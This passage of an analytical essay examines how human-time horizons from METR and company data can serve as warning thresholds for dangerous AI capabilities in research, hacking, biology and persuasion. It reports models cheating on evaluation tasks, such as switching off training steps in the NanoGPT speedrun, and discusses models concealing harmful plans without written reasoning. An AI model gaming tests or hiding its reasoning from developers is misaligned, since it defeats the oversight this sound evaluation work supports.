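A moderate amount of cheating can therefore change the horizon by three doublings. The actual range was wider, at 4.6 doublings or more, which is over 16 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. If a danger began at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be 1.8 doublings short of it by the strictest rule and past it by the other two. The horizons under those two rules are also longer than METR's longest task, so they depend on extending the fitted curve.

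None of the three rules is clearly correct. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Leaving out attempts where it cheated may overstate its ability, because a model might cheat mostly on tasks it can't do. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

Checking for cheating also takes staff time. METR searches for suspicious attempts by hand, by keyword and with language models. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide the final scores. With six attempts at each task, the 31 longest tasks alone produce 186 records for each model.

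### METR's November suite

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from TH2, the new suite of longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of public models on work that could speed up AI research.

According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the central question was how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to other work. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a model's coding and mathematics because a program can score the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

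The longest tasks still depend on estimates, but METR seems to have combined difficulty estimates with timing people, since an appendix by Kinniment and colleagues covers both. A second appendix covers diagnostics for the time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended such checks a month earlier for any suite that adds longer tasks.

The models METR measured reportedly include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models, including Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This is second-hand, but it fits the earlier trend. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra.

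Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar figure without using longer tasks. Naam reports that Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models could do tasks that take skilled people 30–40 hours. This estimate gives some support to the figure of a working week, but it extends the conversion from index scores to hours beyond the models that METR could measure. The method also provides no tasks for testing the next model.

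### Finding the human time of a week-long task

The most direct way to add a rung of 40-hour tasks is to pay people to do them. At METR's rates of $50–$100 an hour, one full attempt costs $2,000–$4,000. Most attempts would probably fail, since the success rate on 16-hour tasks was only 22% in the reanalysis of METR's human data. If the success rate were the same at 40 hours and failed attempts also took the full time, each success would cost about $9,000–$18,000. Getting two successes on each of 46 tasks would cost $840,000–$1.7 million.

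The evaluator could get more people to finish long tasks by offering a large bonus for completion. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR gives little weight to its baseliners' success rates because they had poor incentives to complete long tasks. Timing also becomes less accurate over several days, because someone may solve a problem in the shower and the evaluator won't record that time.

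Expert estimates are far cheaper, but we know least about their accuracy on long tasks. In METR's checks, about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time, or 10 to 160 hours for a 40-hour task. METR could check only tasks that somebody had later completed, and very few of those were long, so the errors on week-long tasks could be larger.

Asking four experts instead of one would cut the typical error to about a factor of two if their mistakes were independent, but all four may forget to count the time people spend on failed approaches.

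The evaluator can check for a shared bias in the estimates by timing people on a random sample of the long tasks. With two successes on each of ten tasks, the evaluator could measure the average bias to within roughly a factor of two and then correct the estimates for all the other tasks. This would cost about $180,000–$360,000 at the prices above. The sample has to be random because people would otherwise choose the tasks that are easiest to finish.

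### Using finished projects

The evaluator can also look for work people have already done. METR tried this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR reconstructed the human effort by interviewing two of the most active contributors and by having Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed.

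Since May 2024, the contestants had made 82 improvements and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain. That equals about 350 successive gains of 1%. If each of those took 16 hours, the whole project would represent about 5,600 hours of work, far more than any evaluator could pay people to repeat.

This does not make the speedrun a 5,600-hour task, because different volunteers could work on different ideas at the same time and the early improvements were probably easier than the later ones. METR also stresses that the 16-hour figure is very uncertain. Contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and that time is hard to remember accurately and barely shows in a list of successful changes. An AI model that estimates effort from that list could easily miss the same hours.

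An open-ended project also has no maximum score. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version of the speedrun and up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, equivalent to roughly 16 and 24 hours of human work. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. A stronger model could score 100 hours on the same task without METR having to write a new one.

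The AI runs can be expensive. If each attempt at a task cost $10,000, testing one model once on every task in a 46-task rung would cost $460,000.

Software that people have already written is another source of long tasks. Cotra notes that AI agents have written a browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, which would take people many weeks or months. The agents' work wasn't perfect, but it was better than their measured horizons suggested. Such projects are well specified and fairly easy to check. But the code of existing compilers and browsers is public, so a model may have learned much of the solution in training. Their version histories show when somebody made a change, but not how many hours it took.

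### Joining short tasks into a long one

An evaluator could instead build a 16-hour task from eight 2-hour tasks with known times. This avoids timing anyone for 16 hours, but each part has to depend on the ones before it, as in "The Last Ones".

Even a chain of eight dependent 2-hour tasks may be easier or harder for AI than an ordinary 16-hour task. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.41 completes 50% of ordinary 16-hour tasks and 77% of 2-hour tasks. If its results on the eight parts are independent and one failure ends the attempt, it completes the chain only 13% of the time. If it can do either all the parts or none of them, for instance because they need the same skill, it completes the chain 77% of the time.

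In a real project, an agent can often find an early error and go back to correct it, while many artificial chains of tasks end at the first wrong answer. Adding up the human times for each task can also misstate how long people would take on the whole chain. They may get faster as they become familiar with the project, or slower because they have to keep track of everything they have done. An evaluator should time a few people on the whole chain before treating the sum as its human time.

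### Predicting human time from AI results

The BRIDGE method from Liu and colleagues needs no new human timings. It starts with a table of which AI models solved which tasks, and fits this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − d)))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty for AI, and k is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The fit estimates θ, d and k from successes and failures alone, even though about half of the possible model-task pairs were missing from Liu and colleagues' data.

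The difficulties have no unit at first, so Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time for the 170 tasks in METR's original suite. The fit was good (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26. The line therefore predicts that a new task two units harder than a typical one-hour task would take a person 5.1 hours.

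They applied this conversion to other collections, including SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and a set of machine learning competitions, and found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months. They call this an independent reproduction of METR's exponential trend, but it is only partly independent. The AI results on the other collections are new, while the conversion into hours comes from METR's human times.

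The method is cheap, since the evaluator pays only for AI runs and often already has the results. It works worst at the top of a ladder, because if no model has solved a task, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench challenges that every model failed. BRIDGE can place a rung reliably only after some system has begun to pass it, which may be too late for a warning.

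Using the predicted times to measure AI systems is also circular. If nearly every agent failed a one-minute desktop task because of a moving advertisement, BRIDGE would predict a long human time for the task. When a new agent learned to handle the advertisement, the evaluator would record a success on a long task, even though a person could do it in a minute.

The error would be hard to notice. Evaluators check a scale by comparing human times with AI difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian did. If the human times were calculated from AI difficulty, the points would lie on a straight line whatever the true times were, and a flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes could never appear.

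BRIDGE is more useful for finding doubtful task times. An evaluator can compare its predictions with expert estimates, then pay people to attempt the tasks where the two differ by more than a factor of four. For tasks that no system has solved, timing people and estimating are still the only direct ways to find out how long the task takes a person.

| Source of the human time | Cost for a 40-hour task | Likely error | Main weakness |
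|---|---|---|---|
| Paid attempts | $9,000–$18,000 per success | Factor of 2 with two successes | Only the fastest or most persistent people finish |
| Expert estimate | Low | Factor of 4, perhaps more | Experts may all forget the same work |
| Finished project | A few interviews | Unknown, probably large | People worked in parallel, and solutions may be public |
| Joined tasks | Timing the parts | Unknown without timing the whole | The chain may be much harder or easier than a natural task |
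| BRIDGE | AI runs only | Moderate at lengths models can solve | No reliable value before a model succeeds |

### How new tasks move old readings

Adding long tasks can change the horizons even of systems far below the top of the range. The table shows how much horizons changed when METR moved from Time Horizon 1 to 1.1 in January, for the models whose horizons METR listed under both versions.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change in doublings |
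|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +0.2 |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +0.1 |

GPT-5 was 4.0 doublings ahead of the November version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 5.9 doublings ahead on the new one. OpenAI released these models 21 months apart, so the implied doubling time fell from 5.2 months to 3.6, although neither model had changed.

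A revision like this can also push a model past a warning threshold. If a developer had set one at 3 hours, GPT-5 would have been below it on the old suite and above it on the new one.

METR changed other things besides the number of long tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. METR also gave 26 of the revised tasks a new human completion time. The 102 tasks that stayed the same make up less than half of the new suite. METR thinks the revised suite is better overall, but says it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks.

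The fall of the GPT-4 models probably looks larger in minutes than it was in ability, because both have horizons on the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. This doesn't explain the rise of GPT-5, whose horizon is well above that range.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Switching to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. Three models tested on the new tasks had almost the same horizons with both programs. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the overall change, though GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with Vivaria.

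### Overlapping the old and new rungs

METR's comparison of the two programs suggests that, in general, extending a ladder should involve changing one thing at a time and testing the same models before and after. The new rungs should also start well below the old top. If the old ladder ends at 16 hours, the new one might have rungs at 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, with the first three shared by both ladders.

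An evaluator could make the change in six steps.

1. Keep a few dozen unrelated tasks on the shared rungs exactly as they are, with the same instructions, scoring and human times. If a task is faulty, remove it from both ladders.
2. Have the same kind of people, and where possible the same individuals, attempt some old and some new tasks of similar length. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons can differ by a large factor with the group of people used as a reference.
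3. Run several models of different ability on both ladders, using the old test software. Start with models that their developers are about to withdraw.
4. Repeat some of those tests with the new software, if it is changing too.
5. Calculate each model's change in doublings. If the changes are similar, shift the old warning level by their average. If they vary with ability, work out a separate shift for each part of the ladder.
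6. Publish both horizons for the next few models, and respond if either one reaches the warning level.

The third step is easy to leave until some models are no longer available. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly for this reason. It ran two, o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, on the new tasks just before their developer withdrew them.

METR's January figures show why the fifth step needs several models. Estimates for the five newest models in the table rose by an average of 0.3 doublings, so a warning level of 5 hours on the old suite corresponds to about 6.1 hours on the new one. Using GPT-5 alone would have given 7.8 hours, and using Opus 4.5 alone would have given 5.5. The average change across all seven models would have been close to zero because the estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell. The adjustment is best based on models near the warning level.

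To measure progress, the evaluator should compare horizons from the same ladder, not one from the old ladder with one from the new. GPT-5's horizon on the old suite and Opus 4.5's on the new suite are 1.2 doublings apart, but the gap is 0.6 when both models are measured on the new suite. METR's trend since 2019 combines the two suites and is useful as history, but the evaluator should base a ladder's next gap on models they have tested on the same tasks.

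Overlap with the old tasks can't correct the human times for the new top rungs, because no old task is that long. If tasks labeled as 64 hours really take people 30, the shared rungs will still agree perfectly. The evaluator therefore also has to time people on a sample of the longest tasks, and should report a range for the top rung until those times are available.

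## When human time overstates the danger

A rung can overstate the danger even when its human times are accurate. Suppose a system passes a 16-hour rung on which every task has clear instructions, needs nothing from outside and allows any number of mistakes. A harmful project that takes a person 16 hours may have none of these features, and the system may fail at it.

### What test tasks leave out

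Kwa and colleagues list five differences between METR's tasks and real work. A program has to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgements. No other agents compete or cooperate with the AI system. Few tasks require it to conserve a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake. The environment hardly changes unless the system changes it. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that most AI benchmarks likewise use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify.

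These differences matter partly because they often add more to the difficulty for AI than to the time a skilled person needs. A careful expert might need only a little longer to break into a network with working alarms than into one without. But an AI system that makes many small mistakes and then repairs them could go from usually succeeding to usually failing, because the first mistake alerts the defenders.

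Kwa and colleagues scored each task of a minute or longer on 16 "messiness factors" that capture such differences. Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the study's main result. The models are now old, though, and the best had a 50% horizon of only about an hour. Kwa and colleagues also found that success had risen about as fast on the messier half as on the rest, so messiness seems to have lowered the models' results without slowing their progress.

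Witkin is also concerned that models may have seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. Witkin could check 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 study, and found 11 with public solutions and another 10 with public tasks but no public solutions. Prior exposure could inflate the results, as with published contest solutions, though METR's simple checks on Claude Opus 4.6 found no sign of memorisation.

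The gap also depends on the subject. In its January note on the method's limits, METR reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for computer tasks that rely on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter, a difference of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. As Marcus points out, a 16-hour software horizon therefore doesn't show that a model can do most things people do in 16 hours. His counterexample is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly.

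Even for real programming jobs, human time doesn't always predict whether a model will succeed. METR's note mentions SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance jobs with known prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success, and the note's author doesn't know why.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

AI companies have better evidence about real work because they can see what their own staff ask agents to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own. The last two rows of this table come from fitting a success curve to the two percentages, placing each group of tasks at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale.

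| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring, and GPT-6 Astra can reportedly do tasks that take a working week. These are about three and four doublings above the 2 hours 13 minutes for OpenAI's own work.

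Much of this difference could come from how the two organisations count hours. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of the same code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know their projects, a horizon of 2 h 13 min would correspond to 11 to 40 hours for newcomers, close to METR's horizons. But OpenAI describes the figure only as the time a human would take, so outsiders can't tell whether this conversion is right.

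The two organisations also judge success differently. METR checks that at least one person can complete each task, and a program scores the result. OpenAI's earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), describes an AI classifier that judges how each session turned out. OpenAI left uncertain outcomes out of its success rates. A researcher may also give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, and the failure counts against the agent even though no person could have done better.

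In the September report, over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks from the previous six months also involved at least one human intervention. An evaluator who counted those as unaided successes would overstate the danger from an AI system acting alone.

The choice of tasks can also distort the trend, and OpenAI warned that this choice may have changed. If researchers give agents only work they expect the agents to finish, the success rate is too high. If researchers assign harder work as the agents improve, the rate rises too slowly.

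The kind of work affected success more than its length did. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. On the October curve, the gap between 79% and 25% is equivalent to doubling a task's length 5.3 times, though some of that gap may be because monitoring tasks are shorter.

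Some of the successes may not be real either. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

### Naam's comparison and the replies

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares such company data with the test results at an 80% success rate. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure matches the one in the table, but Naam calculated it differently, by first raising the reported success rates to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools.

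He used the models' scores on the Epoch index to estimate their 80% horizons on METR's scale. The estimates were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, or a little over five doublings in each case.

Naam accepts that a specialist may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR timed. Allowing for that would reduce the gaps to factors of about four and three, which are two doublings or less. At 3.6 months per doubling, a warning based on the test results would then come six or seven months early instead of a year and a half early.

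His other claim, that the gap is growing, is more serious for a capability ladder, because an evaluator can correct for a constant factor but not a changing one. The growth measured depends heavily on the success rate used. In the OpenAI table, the 80% horizon hardly rose between March and October, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. The agents improved a lot on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

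Neither horizon is precise. If agents had succeeded on 33% rather than 35% of the 4–8 hour tasks in October, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16. Naam's slower trend matters more than the faster growth at 50% unless an attacker can retry safely.

Other evidence from inside the companies suggests that agents are useful despite their failures. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal poll preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus a mid-career engineer's help. A researcher can throw away an agent's bad work and keep the rest, so agents could speed up research substantially even with a low success rate.

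METR's researchers at Anthropic credited AI with most of the company's recent acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Mother Jones quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

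### Work that needs judgement

Many decisions in AI research have no answer that a program can check. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some work of this kind, such as an evaluation-design task on which no model produced anything METR's staff found useful. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Narrowly clearing that bar is evidently not enough to make a design useful to METR's staff.

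In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A system that can't tell a good argument from a weak one may also struggle to choose between research plans, though the test didn't measure that directly.

These results make human time a less reliable warning about automated AI research. A system that can program for a week without help will speed up research less than its time horizon suggests if someone else has to decide which experiments are worth running. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, some people working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas with Codex, the company's programming agent.

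The results apply much less to hacking, because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether a password works or whether they control a machine. The AI system can therefore learn from the outcome without much judgement.

METR has only a few judgement tasks so far. According to Faisal, METR's Matt Putz commented that such work is much harder to study and especially to quantify. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows improvement, but an evaluator can't calculate a doubling time from it.

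### Counting money instead of hours

A long horizon can also overstate what a system adds if people could do the same work more cheaply. METR's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an AI system and people achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure includes the cost of running the AI, computing power for experiments and human wages.

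METR measured AI models' expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun. The Decoder reports that METR valued human labour at $150 an hour, so the 16 hours behind each 1% gain in speed cost roughly $2,500. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At that hourly rate, $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of human work. METR estimates that all the human effort in the contest cost about $250,000.

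The models did well with small budgets but gained less and less from more spending. The contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the models' ideas could go into the project, but many were unoriginal. Some models also cheated, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. A horizon in hours doesn't show these diminishing returns, because each task has a fixed pass mark and the system gets no credit for exceeding it.

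The experiment covered only one project, and METR tested no model newer than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It also measured AI working alone, whereas researchers usually work with AI. METR thinks a team that used AI at the right moments should in theory do better than people or AI alone, but in some of its earlier work people did worse with AI than without it.

In a ladder of capability tests, the measure is most useful when the threat depends on large investments, as automated AI research does. It is less useful for a crime that would earn many times what it costs.

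### When the limit is skill with the hands

Some harmful work requires physical skill, and a system can pass long written tasks without having any. In an everyday example from METR's January note, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours on METR's tasks, a difference of roughly six doublings.

A person can do the physical work for an AI, but then the danger depends on how much the AI helps that person. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in February 2026, that assigned 153 novices to do biology laboratory work with or without AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

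A model may be able to explain in a minute a procedure that would take a novice hours to find and understand. The novice still has to keep cells alive, avoid contamination and notice when something looks wrong, which takes practice. If an evaluator graded written biology questions by human time, a model could answer even those that take people longest while the person using it still failed in the lab.

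AI could still help despite the trial's result. The percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without, so one more success in the AI group would have made the numbers equal. With so few successes, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to nearly tripling it. The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about today's systems. It is a reason to test the laboratory step separately, but not to assume that this step will stop every novice.

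### How much to correct for the gap

A warning test may reasonably err towards alarm, because missing a real danger can do more harm than raising a false alarm. An evaluator who believes that tests overstate AI systems' abilities therefore has a reason not to raise every threshold to compensate.

Suppose a system's horizon on test tasks is eight times its horizon on the harmful work. Without a correction, the warning comes three doublings early, or about 11 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the evaluator corrects by a factor of eight but the true factor is two, the warning comes two doublings late, leaving the developer without safeguards for about seven months. It is safer to correct by the smallest factor the evidence supports.

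That factor should be based on the threat in question. OpenAI's agents had to do whatever tasks its researchers gave them, including vague ones. An attacker can instead choose a poorly defended company or a part of the work that AI does well. AI's average success across an office's jobs may therefore make an attacker seem further from success than they are, even if it is accurate for the office.

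### Making rungs more like harmful work

An evaluator can measure part of the gap by giving each task a messiness score and adding it to the success curve:

log-odds of success = b(log₂ h − log₂ t) − cm

Here m is the number of messy features in the task, such as an active opponent or a goal that no program can score, and c is how much each feature lowers the log-odds. Each feature has the same effect as c/b doublings of task length. The horizon h now refers to tasks with no messy features.

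The best way to estimate c is to build the same task with and without a feature. Suppose a system succeeds on 60% of tasks without an alarm and 40% of the same tasks with one. The alarm lowers the log-odds of success by 0.81. With the slope of 0.41 from the earlier example, that is the same as doubling the human time about twice, so a system with a 20-hour horizon on tasks without the alarm has a 5-hour horizon on tasks with it. If the features have very different effects, each one needs its own c.

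An evaluator can easily add penalties for error to a hacking task, such as ending the attempt when the system sets off an alarm or allowing only a few wrong passwords. Small risks add up quickly over a long attack. With a 2% chance of detection at each of 32 steps, a system that would otherwise succeed half the time succeeds only 26% of the time. With a 5% chance, it succeeds 10% of the time.

People also slow down when mistakes are penalized, so the evaluator has to time them again with the penalties in place. If an expert takes 40 hours instead of 20, the task moves up the scale by one doubling, and c should cover only the difficulty not already reflected in the extra hours. The evaluator should also report the score without penalties, because some real targets have no alarms.

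Messiness scores still leave out differences the evaluator hasn't thought of, and only a comparison with real work can reveal them. For hacking, the work could come from penetration testers, who attack clients' systems with permission and record their hours. The evaluator would give AI systems the same jobs in a safe copy of the network, have specialists judge the results, and compare the horizon on these jobs with the one on the ladder. The sample should include jobs the testers failed at, or it will again consist of the cleanest tasks.

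Repeating the comparison in each round would show whether the gap is growing, as Naam believes. If the horizon rises fourfold on the ladder but only twofold on the real jobs, the dangerous level is now one doubling higher on the ladder. The evaluator then has to update that level before choosing where to set the next warning.

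## When human time understates the danger

Some dangerous abilities involve only short tasks, which evaluators expect to be harmless when they grade tests by human time. A specialist can explain in minutes why an experiment failed, and a skilled talker can change someone's mind in a quarter of an hour. An AI system can also repeat a short task thousands of times. A system can therefore become dangerous while its time horizon is still far below the first warning level.

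### Minutes of work after years of training

Human time is counted from when a person sees the task, so it leaves out the years they spent learning to do it. This matters most when attackers mainly lack people with the right knowledge. If a specialist trained for four years, at 2,000 hours a year, and then solves a problem in 10 minutes, counting the training would move that problem up the scale by 15.6 doublings. But the same training serves thousands of tasks, and nobody can say how much of it any one of them needs.

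The Virology Capabilities Test measures this kind of knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, made it with the Center for AI Safety. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio describes 322 questions about practical laboratory work, mostly about why an experiment went wrong. Many depend on images or on tacit knowledge, which people pick up in the lab and seldom write down. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material.

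In the recommended format, each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select every correct one and no others. This all-or-nothing rule makes scores look low. Someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time gets a six-statement question right only 23% of the time, about the same as experts score. A score of 57% would require judging 91% of the statements correctly.

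| Test-taker | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | With images | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | With images | 52% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | With images | 57% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | With images | 58% |
| Experts | Text only, July 2026 version | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Text only, July 2026 version | 56.4% |

GPT-5.5 and, before it, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than every expert who took the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of about 54%. The text-only results come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, which compared 13 open-weight models. GLM-5.2 did best. The developer of an open-weight model can't control who uses it.

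Differences of a few points between the newest models mean little. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, an update to the test software raised the older Mythos 5 from 56% to 59% and lowered Claude Opus 5 from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* counted the test as an exception among biology question sets, most of which saturated quickly. The test still isn't saturated, but the scores of Anthropic's strongest models have hardly changed since April.

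A high score means that a model can answer questions few people can, but it isn't evidence that someone could use those answers in a laboratory. In the randomised biology trial, novices did no better with AI than without it.

The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gave 57 people a task in analysing and designing biological sequences and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic's June system card for Mythos 5 describes them as coming from the leading edge of the US labour market in this field. Mythos 5 did better than three quarters of them at designing sequences and better than nine tenths at predicting how sequences would behave. Measured in hours, the task is close to the time horizon that GPT-5 had in 2025, but very few people could do it well.

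Anthropic also tested whether a model can stand in for a specialist over a longer project. Biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. In June, two of the three teams without a plant specialist beat all three teams with one. In September, with Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the other teams.

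Each exercise had only five or six teams, so their order could easily have been due to chance. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the world's leading specialists in weapons work, because it produces few new ideas, judges strategy poorly and makes mistakes that only an expert is likely to catch. A novice is likely to miss those mistakes and build on them, so the model may add less to a novice's abilities than its test scores suggest.

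### Persuasion in 14 minutes

Some harms, such as fraud or political manipulation, consist of many short conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI model. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

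| Persuader | Average shift towards the position |
|---|---|
| People recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The shifts are measured against a chat about a non-political topic. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

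Human time can't show these differences, because a conversation takes about as long whether a beginner or a champion holds it. A 14-minute task is also 6.1 doublings shorter than a 16-hour task, so an evaluator watching for long tasks would ignore it.

The AI models' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. An AI can therefore be dangerous because it does an ordinary task faster than any person could, and a scale based on human speed doesn't measure that.

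In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and one with a professional canvasser by 7 pence.

When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The decline matters less for fraud, where the victim only has to agree once, than for an attempt to change a country's politics. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that it is hard to hold a stranger's attention for 14 minutes outside a paid study. The evaluator would do better to grade this threat by how large the effect is, how long it lasts and how many people the system can reach.

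### What a model can do without writing out its reasoning

Tasks that take people only minutes may also matter when the danger is a model hiding what it is doing. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, which gives their developers a chance to notice a harmful plan. Anthropic's risk assessment covers models that act against their developers' intentions and conceal it, and the company found somewhat stronger covert abilities in Mythos 5.1 than in earlier models.

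For this threat, the evaluator needs a separate time horizon for work the model does without written reasoning. The method can stay the same, with timed tasks and a fitted success curve, except that the model has to answer immediately. A model might have a horizon of 10 hours with written reasoning and 5 minutes without it. The second is 6.9 doublings lower, but five minutes of a person's thought could be enough to recognise a test or decide where to hide a fault in a program. The warning level should therefore depend on how much planning the concealment requires, not on how long the whole harmful project takes.

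### A thousand two-hour jobs

Human time measures one person's hours, but an AI system can run as many copies as its user can pay for. A criminal might plan to break into 100 small firms, where each break-in takes a skilled person 2 hours. An evaluator who adds up the hours would rate the threat as a 200-hour task. A system with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours would then seem 6.6 doublings short of carrying out the plan, or two years away at 3.6 months per doubling.

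If the criminals run 1,000 copies of the system against 1,000 similar firms, they can expect about 500 successful break-ins, five times as many as they planned. Even a 10% success rate would give them their 100. They don't need a system that can complete a 200-hour task, so the threat should be graded at 2 hours, a level the system has already reached.

The result is less certain than with 1,000 different people, because the copies share the same weaknesses. If every firm uses a defence the system can't get past, all 1,000 attempts fail.

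Copies of a model can also attempt the same problem. Reflection gave its Beam model ten computational biology problems, three times each. The model passed 23 of the 28 attempts that finished, but solved all ten problems at least once. A program could recognise the correct answers, so a user would have kept only those.

Later attempts can build on earlier ones too. When Anthropic showed three models eight reports of previous attempts at the Dyno task, the models improved on nearly every measure. They also had a larger allowance of time and text in this version, which may explain some of the gain.

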